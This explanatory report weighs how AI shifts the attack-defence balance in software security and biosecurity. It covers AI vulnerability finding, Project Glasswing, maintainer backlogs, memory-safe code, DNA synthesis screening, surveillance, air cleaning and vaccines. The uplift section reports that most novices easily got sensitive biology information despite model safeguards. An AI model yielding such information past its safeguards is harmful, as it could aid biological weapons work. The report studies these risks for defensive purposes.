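People who find software flaws are also giving makers less time before they publish them. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and publishes the flaw after an agreed period. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will cut this period from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic says that people increasingly use AI to find the same flaws independently, so it no longer expects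 a flaw to stay private for months.

Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch becomes available, instead of 45. An organisation that takes 40 days to update would have finished 5 days before publication under the old rule, but will finish 10 days after it under the new one. The new deadline makes that organisation less safe unless attackers would have found the flaw anyway, in which case the old deadline gave it less protection than it seemed to. Anthropic plans to negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure.

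### Finding, proving and patching flaws automatically

A cyber reasoning system is software that finds vulnerabilities, proves they are real and writes patches without human help. The US defence research agency DARPA paid teams to build such systems in its AI Cyber Challenge, and AI companies now offer services that do parts of this job.

The search for flaws usually combines two methods. The first, fuzzing, feeds a program millions of altered inputs while a tool monitors it for crashes. Fuzzing is inexpensive and can run continuously, but it can miss flaws that depend on an unlikely sequence of events. The second method uses a language model to search the source code for places where the programmer's assumptions might fail. The model can detect that one part of a program relies on data that another part never checked, even if no crash has occurred.

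Either method produces many false alarms, so the system next tries to prove each suspected flaw by triggering it in an isolated copy of the program. If a checking tool detects the expected fault, a developer who receives the report can reproduce it in minutes. Some serious flaws are much harder to prove this way. For example, a website that shows one customer another customer's bill doesn't crash, and only someone who knows what the site is for can tell that this is a flaw.

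The system then writes a patch, rebuilds the program and repeats the test that exposed the flaw. It also runs the project's own tests to check that everything else still works, and it may search for similar flaws nearby. Passing these tests is good evidence that a patch works, but a patch could pass them all and still disable a rarely used feature that some people rely on. So maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, normally review a patch before they accept it.

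A British government trial divided the work in a similar way. *When AI leaves the lab* describes one department's setup, in which a model treated the output of ordinary scanning tools as leads and read the source code. A second stage investigated whether several small weaknesses could combine into a serious one, and a third checked that each finding was viable. Another department turned an audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for an AI model, so that later audits would need less expert time. Across the whole trial, participants made 407 findings, some of them critical.

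The method also works on mature software that experts have examined for decades. In October, Ticong (2026) reported in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* that Anthropic's model Claude had found 493 security issues in 25 open-source projects. Some were protections that had silently stopped working, and others led to fixes in OpenSSH, which administrators worldwide use to log in to remote computers.

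Maintainers seem more likely to fix a flaw when the report includes careful proof. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) describes a small AI-assisted search that his own organisation runs. The organisation found 120 flaws in 15 projects and reported each one to the maintainers only after a second check and with reproducible evidence. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small and Cornelißen chose the projects, but the result suggests that many maintainers will act on verified reports.

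### Giving defenders the best models first

Differential access means giving defenders a capable AI system earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than the general public. When both sides have a dual-use tool, it can help attackers first, so even a short head start could be useful if defenders patch the vulnerabilities they find before it ends.

Project Glasswing is the largest trial of the idea. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release and gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software. According to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reported that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws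 by early June.

Outsiders can't check most of what the partners did, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly. Anthropic publishes running totals for its separate reports to open-source projects, which outsiders can check. The totals on 2 November were:

| Open-source findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws generated by AI models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
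| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Checking and patching were both bottlenecks. People had checked only about 17% of the suspected flaws, and maintainers had patched about 12% of the number reported to them. The rows are not successive steps in a single process, because some maintainers asked Anthropic to send them unchecked reports.

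VulnCheck's critical *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an even lower count of 217 fixes, and points out that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws since September but just 15 fixes. Cornelißen explains that the 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of how much safer the software has become.

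VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. It takes this as a sign that the findings matter little to attackers. That may be right, but the number would also be low if maintainers patched the flaws before attackers knew of them. Testing which explanation is right would require comparing these flaws with equally serious ones that defenders found late.

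The 94.2% share of findings that proved valid covers only those that outside firms checked. Valid findings also include duplicates and flaws that maintainers may choose not to fix, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). The figure shows that the model rarely reports flaws that don't exist, but it doesn't measure how many findings were worth a maintainer's time.

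Anthropic had more success where it controlled the whole process. It fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Internal issues may be easier to fix than flaws in public software, so the two totals aren't directly comparable. But a company that owns the code, employs the engineers and runs the servers can find a flaw and install the fix without persuading anyone else.

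The size of the defenders' head start is debatable. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders mostly needed help finding and fixing flaws. Nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

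Safeguards extend the head start because approved defenders are exempt from restrictions that stop other users. In October, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its programme for verifying security professionals, creating three tiers of access (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). But someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and rules strict enough to keep out attackers with a plausible company website can also shut out a volunteer who maintains an important program alone.

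The National Academies expect controlled access to give defenders only a temporary head start, because comparable models will spread. The attackers described in the NCSC's November warning were already using open models and resold access. Differential access works best when defenders use the extra months to make lasting improvements, which depends on how fast they can turn findings into installed patches.

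### Why fixing lags behind finding

A company can now find more software flaws cheaply by running more copies of a model, but fixing them still takes the time of a few people who know the software. For much of the world's open-source software, these people are volunteers working in their spare time. A maintainer has to understand the report, reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, and write or review a change that won't break programs that depend on the old behaviour. They may then have to repeat the fix for several older versions.

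As reports of vulnerabilities in curl multiplied, a smaller share of them proved genuine. Curl is a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and a vast number of other devices. From 2019 the project paid rewards, called bug bounties, to people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the programme in January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he wrote that it had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000, but that the genuine share of reports had fallen from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025.

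AI had changed the economics of the bounty by making convincing reports cheap. Suppose a report costs a dollar to generate and has a 1% chance of earning $500. Someone who sends a hundred of them spends $100 and earns $500 on average. If each takes an hour to check, the project spends a hundred hours and $500 to learn about one flaw, which it might have found faster by searching its own code. Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to send worthless reports.

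Better models then improved the quality of AI reports, but curl's maintainers struggled to keep up with them. Anthropic says maintainers went from receiving mostly worthless AI reports to receiving good ones, but curl's maintainers still had to check each one. In May, they spent hours on five Mythos findings labelled as confirmed and accepted one, a low-severity flaw. Since 26 October, the project has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public because it can't handle them all in private. Cornelißen reports that the project blamed an "avalanche" of reports.

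Severity ratings add to maintainers' work. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When almost every finding is rated high or critical, maintainers can't use the rating to decide what to read first.

Anthropic responded in October by launching OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings from its strongest models to projects that sign up, before anyone at Anthropic has checked them. This removes the bottleneck at Anthropic by leaving the checking to maintainers, who know the code best but have the least time. VulnCheck reports that of 34 published findings sent to curl, the project decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine.

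Glasswing's figures may somewhat overstate the lag. Anthropic's ledger of reports grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 in about two months, so many maintainers had only recently received their reports. Some of the unfixed flaws will also be too minor to be worth fixing. Even so, paying for maintainers' time, reproducible evidence with each report or ready-made patches would shorten the backlog more than funding another scanning tool. Grants for defensive tools from OpenAI and others could also help, if the tools help people fix flaws as well as find them.

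### Rewriting code in memory-safe languages

Defenders can also reduce the number of flaws there are to find. In older languages such as C and C++, programmers manage memory themselves, and a small mistake can make a program read or overwrite data it shouldn't. Large software companies have historically traced about 70% of their serious vulnerabilities to these memory errors. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Java, prevent nearly all of them, either by rejecting code that might contain one before the program runs or by checking for them as it runs.

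Google's Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones, is the best-documented case. Memory errors made up 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024 (Vander Stoep and Rebert, 2024, *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*). Their number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 (Vander Stoep, 2022, *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13*). In 2025, their share of vulnerabilities dropped below 20% for the first time.

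Android's developers achieved this by writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most of the old code alone. This worked because flaws are most common in new code and become rarer as developers find and fix them. Vander Stoep and Rebert estimate that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. Once a project stops adding unsafe code, the old code becomes safer over time without being rewritten, so developers can save full rewrites for the parts most exposed to attackers.

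The safer code also seems to take less work to maintain. In *Rust in Android* (2025), Vander Stoep reports that developers withdrew changes written in Rust about a quarter as often as changes in C++, and that Rust changes spent 25% less time in review. Developers had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, and they fixed it before release. Google's older code had about a thousand per million lines. People have had decades to find flaws in the older code, which biases the comparison slightly in Rust's favour, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

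Having fewer flaws helps defenders even if attackers have equally good tools, as in the earlier comparison of programs with ten and 100 flaws. Safer languages also spare maintainers and users the work of patching the flaws they prevent.

The main limit of memory-safe languages is that they prevent only mistakes in handling memory. A program in Rust can still have a weak password or show private data to the wrong person. The weaknesses that the NCSC saw attackers exploiting in late 2026, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs, would mostly remain after a rewrite. The benefits also arrive slowly. Android took five years to cut the share of its vulnerabilities caused by memory errors from 76% to 24%, even with one wealthy company in charge of the code. Automated translation could speed this up, but a translated program can contain new errors, and someone still has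 to check that it behaves like the old one.

### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification goes further and proves mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. The proof covers every possible input, while ordinary testing tries only some of them. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need around 10²² years to test them all.

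To verify a program, developers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. They then write a proof that the code satisfies the specification, and a separate program called a proof checker checks each step. If the proof passes and its assumptions hold, no input can make the code violate the specification. Lohn notes that even a superintelligent AI couldn't break such software directly, so defenders could concentrate on protecting the assumptions, such as the reliability of the hardware.

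The standard example of verified software is seL4, a small kernel, the part of an operating system that controls everything else. Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that its 8,700 lines of C match their specification. The proof took around 20 person-years and ran to about 200,000 lines. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code, which explains why developers have verified so little software.

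As part of a DARPA programme, engineers rebuilt the software of the Little Bird, an unmanned military helicopter, around verified components, including such a kernel. Hackers then had access to one part of its computer system and six weeks to reach the rest, but they couldn't (Hartnett, 2016, *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed*). Most of the software on board was unverified, but the verified parts kept the other parts separate from one another, so a flaw in one didn't give an attacker control of the aircraft.

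This suggests a strategy that takes less work than proving everything. Developers can verify only the small components that isolate the others from each other or handle encryption, and accept that the remaining code has flaws. AI could extend this strategy to much more software, because models can now write long proofs and a proof checker rejects any that are wrong. Defenders therefore don't have to trust the model, but they still have to trust the specification. If the specification for a medical records system omits the rule that patients can't read each other's records, a program that lets them do so can still have a valid proof.

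## Why does biology favour attackers, and which defences could change that?

Researchers think biology favours attackers partly because defences take longer to reach people than software patches take to reach users. Software makers can send a patch to every user within hours of writing it, but even a fast vaccine takes months to develop, test and distribute, and the pathogen keeps spreading in the meantime. Some defences could narrow the gap, including a few that work against pathogens nobody has identified yet.

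### Five asymmetries

*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (Aveggio, Patel, Nevo and Webster, 2025), a paper for the US research organisation RAND, identifies five broad asymmetries between attackers and defenders. Four of them favour attackers. Turner (2025) summarises all five in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*.

A contagious pathogen multiplies without further effort from the attacker, while defenders have to make and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Attacking is also cheaper. Turner estimates that making a pathogen costs perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccine doses, stockpiles and staff cost billions. An attacker can pick any of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an engineered one, and defenders have to prepare for them all. An attacker who fails can also try again, and a single pathogen that gets past the defenders could cause a global catastrophe.

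Only access to knowledge and materials favours defenders. Governments, universities and drug companies have more money and better equipment than a terrorist group, and they can work in the open. Turner warns that this advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to get. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who also sees an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology but thinks better technology could conceivably shift the balance toward defence.

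The cost comparison overstates the attackers' advantage. It compares the price of one batch of a pathogen with the price of vaccinating the world, and it leaves out the cost of failed attacks. If an attempt costs $500,000 and one in a thousand succeeds, each success costs $500 million on average. Much of the defenders' spending is also useful without an attack, because vaccine factories and clean indoor air protect people from natural diseases too.

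The range of threats matters mainly for defences that target one pathogen at a time, such as vaccines. An air filter removes infectious particles whatever virus they carry.

### Why attacks have been rare

Biological attackers have done surprisingly little harm given the advantages they seem to have. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo had both trained scientists and plenty of money, and tried repeatedly to use biological weapons in the early 1990s. It isn't known to have killed anyone with them, though it did kill people with a nerve agent, including at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

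Working in secret is a large part of the difficulty. A covert group can't advertise for staff or ask outside experts why an experiment failed, and every purchase may attract attention. Repeated failure is riskier than the fourth asymmetry implies, because each attempt is another chance to be caught, as it is for a hacker working through layers of defence.

Secrecy is much less of an obstacle for a state, or for someone who already works in a suitable laboratory. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme for decades, and an accidental release from one of its facilities killed more than 60 people in 1979. In the United States, letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent them. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the knowledge and materials that are supposed to be the defenders' only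 advantage.

The historical record is also too short to be very reassuring. Nobody is known to have started a pandemic deliberately, but even if the chance of a deliberate pandemic were 2% a year, 50 years would pass without one about 36% of the time. The record is compatible with that risk and also with one a hundred times smaller.

RAND's conclusion is consistent with the rarity of attacks if the two reflect different stages of an attack. Before a release, attackers have to do difficult work in secret, and defenders have many chances to stop them. After a contagious pathogen is released, speed and cost favour the attacker. AI could therefore do the most damage by making the work before a release easier.

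### How much AI helps beginners

By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 was outperforming 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. But answering questions is only part of laboratory work. Researchers measure the practical effect as uplift, which is how much better people do with a tool than without it.

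Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest laboratory trial so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The others had only the ordinary internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that model how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each result.

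| Share of participants who succeeded | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| All three core tasks, as experts and forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks in the trial and estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, and that an effect above 2.6 is unlikely. The AI group also got further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the trial tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows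 how to handle equipment better than text does.

AI helped far more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the most involved ones. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests experts had also taken. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, with ten people taking the written tests and 47 others doing the programming tasks. The models often scored higher on their own than the people using them did, so the participants could have used them more effectively.

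Tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from practice rather than reading, could explain the gap between the two studies. So could bad advice from the AI. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the Active Site records for a task that begins with planning on a computer. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had planned correctly and that 12 of them, about 21%, had then succeeded in the laboratory. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate for the practical part to as much as 41%. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore less of a barrier than it had seemed.

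Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, but the reanalysis didn't test beginners with the new models. The tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 that Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* didn't either. They measure what the model can do alone, including in a simulated laboratory. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from their team's laboratory experience that inexperience is a weak protection. Their view is informed opinion, but it is consistent with the direction of the reanalysis.

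Better evidence would not be very expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, because companies release new models faster than anyone can complete a trial. A large effect would change expert opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a future study found fivefold uplift.

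All of these trials studied beginners, who may not be the greatest worry. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development." A trained scientist already has the practical skills that most of the participants lacked, so a small improvement could matter more. METR notes that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and the research needs closer supervision.

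According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to beginners. Another proposal is to restrict the most sensitive biological data. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a researcher named Guerra proposes tiers of access so that legitimate scientists could still use these data. Such restrictions slow some research and can't recall data that are already public.

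### Checking orders for DNA

Many researchers buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In DNA synthesis screening, the company checks the order and the customer before making anything. Software compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences that could contribute to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Most orders raise no concern and go ahead. When the software finds a match, a biologist decides whether the sequence is a concern, because dangerous organisms share many harmless genes with ordinary ones. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order.

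Screening is cheap and acts before a release, when the balance is most favourable to defenders. If a company receives 100,000 orders a year, its software flags 1% of them, and a biologist spends half an hour on each flagged order, the reviews would take 500 hours, less than a third of one person's working year. At $100 an hour, they would cost $50,000, or 50 cents for each order received.

It is hard to know how many attacks screening has prevented, since people it deters leave no record. Tests of the software are more informative. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers, reported in *Science* that AI design tools could alter proteins of concern enough for some screening software to miss them. The team told the software's makers privately before publishing, and after an update the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team worked entirely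 on computers, so nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would have been harmful. But the results show that screening software needs regular updates, as antivirus software does.

Most screening checks whether a sequence resembles one already on a list, so it protects best against known threats. The company Fourth Eon Biosecurity is trying to make screening more general by predicting what a sequence does instead of only checking what it resembles.

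Incomplete coverage may matter more than flaws in the screening software. Many leading US companies already apply such standards, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026). But customers can choose their supplier, so if nine companies in ten screen their orders, the protection is much less than 90%. Each company also sees only the orders it receives. Benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, remove the outside supplier, so their makers would need to screen buyers and build checks into the equipment.

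A US Senate bill would address all of these gaps. Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make companies screen both orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. According to BillTrack50, it also covers companies that make or distribute synthesis equipment.

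PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* adds that the bill provides for a federal list of sequences of concern, audits, and ways to compare orders across companies without exposing customers' private data. Civil penalties could reach $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for a company. The company penalty is fifteen times the yearly cost of screening in the example above, so a company that expected an audit would have a financial reason to comply. As of April 2026, AIP's tracking page for the bill, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, listed no action since the bill's introduction. The bill would leave the regulation of suppliers in other countries to their own governments.

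Screening gives attackers little they could use, except possibly the list of what to check for. Companies could screen with a detailed public list, but anyone else could learn from it what experts fear most. Governments therefore have to decide which parts to share only with companies that screen.

### Detecting a pathogen nobody was looking for

Metagenomic surveillance looks for pathogens by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater. Analysts set aside what they recognise as harmless, then search the rest for relatives of known pathogens, signs of engineering, or a sequence that becomes more common each week, as it would in a growing outbreak. An ordinary medical test looks for a particular pathogen that a doctor suspects, but this method doesn't require choosing a target in advance, so it can detect almost any pathogen whose genetic material reaches the sample.

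The cost of sequencing sewage to detect a new virus depends on how early the warning has to come. Suppose that when 1% of a city's people have caught the virus in the past week, one in ten million fragments in the sewage comes from it, and analysts need 100 such fragments to be confident. They would have to sequence a billion fragments per sample. At a dollar per million fragments, each sample would cost $1,000, and daily samples at 100 sites would cost about $37 million a year.

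Detecting the virus when only 0.1% of people have caught it takes ten times as much sequencing, which costs about $370 million a year. If infections double every four days, the extra sequencing brings the warning forward by about 13 days. Each further 13 days multiplies the cost by ten. These figures are invented, and viruses differ greatly in how much of their genetic material ends up in sewage, but the pattern holds whenever an outbreak grows exponentially. A modest network is therefore good value, while an extremely sensitive one is very expensive. Sampling places where infected people are likely to arrive first, such as airports, can gain the same time for less money.

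A programme that tested volunteers arriving at four American airports found two new versions of the Omicron variant of Covid, one 7 days and the other 43 days before anyone else in the country reported it (Wegrzyn and colleagues, 2022). However, the programme was looking for variants of a known virus. A completely new pathogen would be harder to recognise, and analysts would need to be surer of their result before asking a government to act.

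A warning protects people only if they have the means to act on it. Thirteen days' notice would let hospitals distribute masks they already own, but it isn't long enough to build a factory. Surveillance is therefore most useful to a country that has also paid for other defences. It is of little use to an attacker, though governments still have to protect the privacy of the people they sample.

### Masks, filters and ultraviolet light

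Vaccines may come too late, or not at all. A RAND report on physical approaches to civilian biodefence considers this possibility and examines three catastrophic scenarios, including a pathogen that spreads rapidly from person to person. Masks, filters and ultraviolet light could help, because they act on the air people breathe and work against any airborne pathogen. They do little against diseases that spread through food, insects or touch.

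A respirator is a mask that seals against the face, so nearly all the air passes through its filter. US workplace rules assume that a properly fitted half-face respirator cuts the contaminants the wearer inhales to a tenth, and that a full-face one with the right filters cuts them to a fiftieth. Reusable rubber models cost tens of dollars and last for years in storage. If they cost $40 each, a government could stockpile enough for 50 million essential workers for $2 billion. This would let hospitals, power stations and food suppliers keep running while others stayed at home.

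Respirators protect only people who wear them, so their benefit depends on how many people do. In the best large trial of masks, Abaluck and colleagues (2022) gave out free cloth or surgical masks in villages across Bangladesh and encouraged people to wear them. The share who wore one properly rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed Covid infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. Because the trial tested a campaign to promote masks, most of which fitted loosely, we can't infer from it what would happen if nearly everyone wore a respirator during a much deadlier outbreak, when people would have a stronger reason to do so.

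Filters and ultraviolet light don't require people to change their behaviour. Engineers often use the Wells–Riley equation to estimate the risk of infection in a shared room as 1 − e^(−*d*), where *d* is the dose a person is expected to inhale. If fresh air or filters remove particles four times as fast, *d* falls to about a quarter once the air has mixed. For a person with a *d* of 0.5, that lowers the chance of infection from 39% to about 12%.

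A portable filter for one room costs a few hundred dollars, and building owners can often put better filters in their existing ventilation systems. Gettings and colleagues (2021) compared primary schools in the US state of Georgia during the Covid pandemic. Cases were 35% lower in schools that brought in more fresh air than in schools that did nothing about ventilation, and 48% lower in those that also filtered the air. The schools were not randomly assigned, so those that improved their air may also have been more careful in other ways.

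Far-ultraviolet light could clean air faster than most filters. Hospitals have long used conventional ultraviolet lamps to kill germs, but their light can injure skin and eyes, so it has to shine above people's heads or in empty rooms. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength, and the outermost layers of the skin and eye absorb most of it before it reaches living cells, so the lamps can shine while people are in the room.

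Eadie and colleagues (2022) continuously sprayed bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that far-ultraviolet lamps reduced the airborne bacteria by more than 98% within five minutes. Buonanno and colleagues (2024) tested the lamps in a room where people were working and measured a 99.8% reduction in an airborne mouse virus.

Evidence that ultraviolet light prevents disease is more mixed. Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Peru to groups of guinea pigs. Without ultraviolet light, 35% of the animals became infected, compared with 9.5% when conventional ultraviolet lamps shone near the ward's ceiling. In a randomised trial in four Australian care homes, Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) found that germicidal ultraviolet lamps had no significant effect on the main measure of respiratory infections, although a secondary analysis suggested that infections fell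 by about 12%.

The contrast makes sense if people catch many of their infections in places without lamps. The guinea pigs breathed only treated air, while care-home residents also spent time in their bedrooms and with visitors. If 30% of infections happen in rooms with lamps, even perfect lamps can directly prevent only about 30% of all infections. Far-ultraviolet lamps also produce some ozone, which can irritate the lungs and react with other chemicals in the air, so researchers still need to work out how much light is safe in poorly ventilated rooms.

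None of these measures has to be perfect, because their effects multiply. Suppose each patient would infect three others. If respirators halve that number, each patient infects 1.5 people, and after ten rounds of transmission there are 58 times as many new cases as at the start. If cleaner air halves the number again, each patient infects 0.75 people, and after ten rounds new cases have fallen by 94%. A funder who pays for only one measure could slow the outbreak without stopping it.

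Masks, filters and lamps are about as defensive as technology can be. An attacker might wear a respirator, but respirators are already on sale. Cleaner air would also prevent colds and flu every winter, so schools and offices have a reason to pay for it even if no attack comes.

### Vaccines and drugs for a particular pathogen

Defenders can't finish a vaccine until they know which pathogen they face. Scientists published the Covid virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine in March, and Britain authorised a vaccine in December, 326 days after the sequence appeared. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimate that Covid vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use.

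The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a pathogen. Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimate that this would have prevented about eight million more Covid deaths if manufacturers had also produced and delivered the doses faster.

Vaccine trials and manufacturing now take much longer than design. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. AI can speed up only some of the remaining work, because volunteers' immune systems still take weeks to respond and a trial has to run long enough to reveal common side effects. Researchers can do some of the testing in advance by trialling prototype vaccines for each family of viruses. When a new member of a family appears, they can adapt the closest prototype.

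Vaccines cost much more than filters or screening. The US government spent around $18 billion on Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop and buy Covid vaccines. Factories also have to stay ready between outbreaks, when they have few customers, so governments sometimes promise to buy vaccines in advance. But governments can also withdraw support, as the US health department did in August 2025 when it began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type developed fastest against Covid.

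Drugs are in a similar position, though some could be useful sooner. An antibody treatment targets one pathogen, so its makers have to know which one. A broad-spectrum antiviral drug interferes with something that many viruses need, so a government could stockpile it before an outbreak. Few drugs work well against a wide range of viruses, because viruses share little machinery and depend on human cells for most of what they do. A drug that blocks the cell functions viruses depend on can harm the patient.

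In April 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, an AI model for biology research. Later that year, it began a programme to help with vaccines and other biological defences. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced free access to the model for vetted developers of defensive tools, including tools for screening, early detection and protection without drugs. Selected public-health and biodefence agencies of the US government and its allies can also apply. This is differential access, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but for biology instead of software.

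The first partners work on several of the defences described here. Fourth Eon is testing the model for DNA screening, and CEPI received access for its work on faster vaccines. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is exploring whether the model can help its scientists choose promising drugs and vaccines to test. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to screen altered enzymes for treatments. The announcement describes plans and early experiments, so it can't show whether defenders have become faster. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* extended sponsored access to eligible university laboratories. That could help many more researchers, but OpenAI has to vet more people each time it expands access.

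In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange argues that AI protein design is neutral between attack and defence, because people can use it about as easily to worsen a disease as to block one. Moulange concludes that neutral tools are not good enough in a field that already favours attackers. Even if such a tool made both sides' designs twice as good, attackers would keep their advantage, because pathogens spread by themselves while vaccines have to be manufactured.

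This is a good reason to restrict the most capable design tools, but the vetted access that OpenAI offers may be more useful than it implies. Like Glasswing, such access can help defenders for as long as attackers lack a similar model. Moulange would also judge any such programme by whether defenders use the tools.

### Tracing an attack to its source

Attackers who expect to be identified have a reason not to attack. Investigators can try to identify them by comparing the pathogen's genetic sequence with samples from known laboratories and looking for signs of engineering. These methods can help with many pathogens, but they work best when laboratories have already sequenced many samples of the pathogen in question.

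The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters shows the uses and limits of genetic tracing. Investigators found rare mutations in the anthrax and matched them to a flask at a US Army laboratory. The FBI then used conventional detective work to narrow the list of people with access, but it took until 2008 to prepare charges against a scientist there, who died before prosecutors could bring them. A 2011 review by the US National Research Council concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from.

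Software has since become better at recognising who engineered a piece of DNA. It looks for patterns in the parts designers prefer and the way they join them. Crook and colleagues (2022) describe a competition to match engineered DNA to one of more than 1,300 laboratories. The best entry's first guess was right about 82% of the time. The laboratories had openly contributed the DNA to a public collection, so the software had examples of their earlier work. A secret laboratory would have contributed nothing, so the software could at best suggest where its staff had trained.

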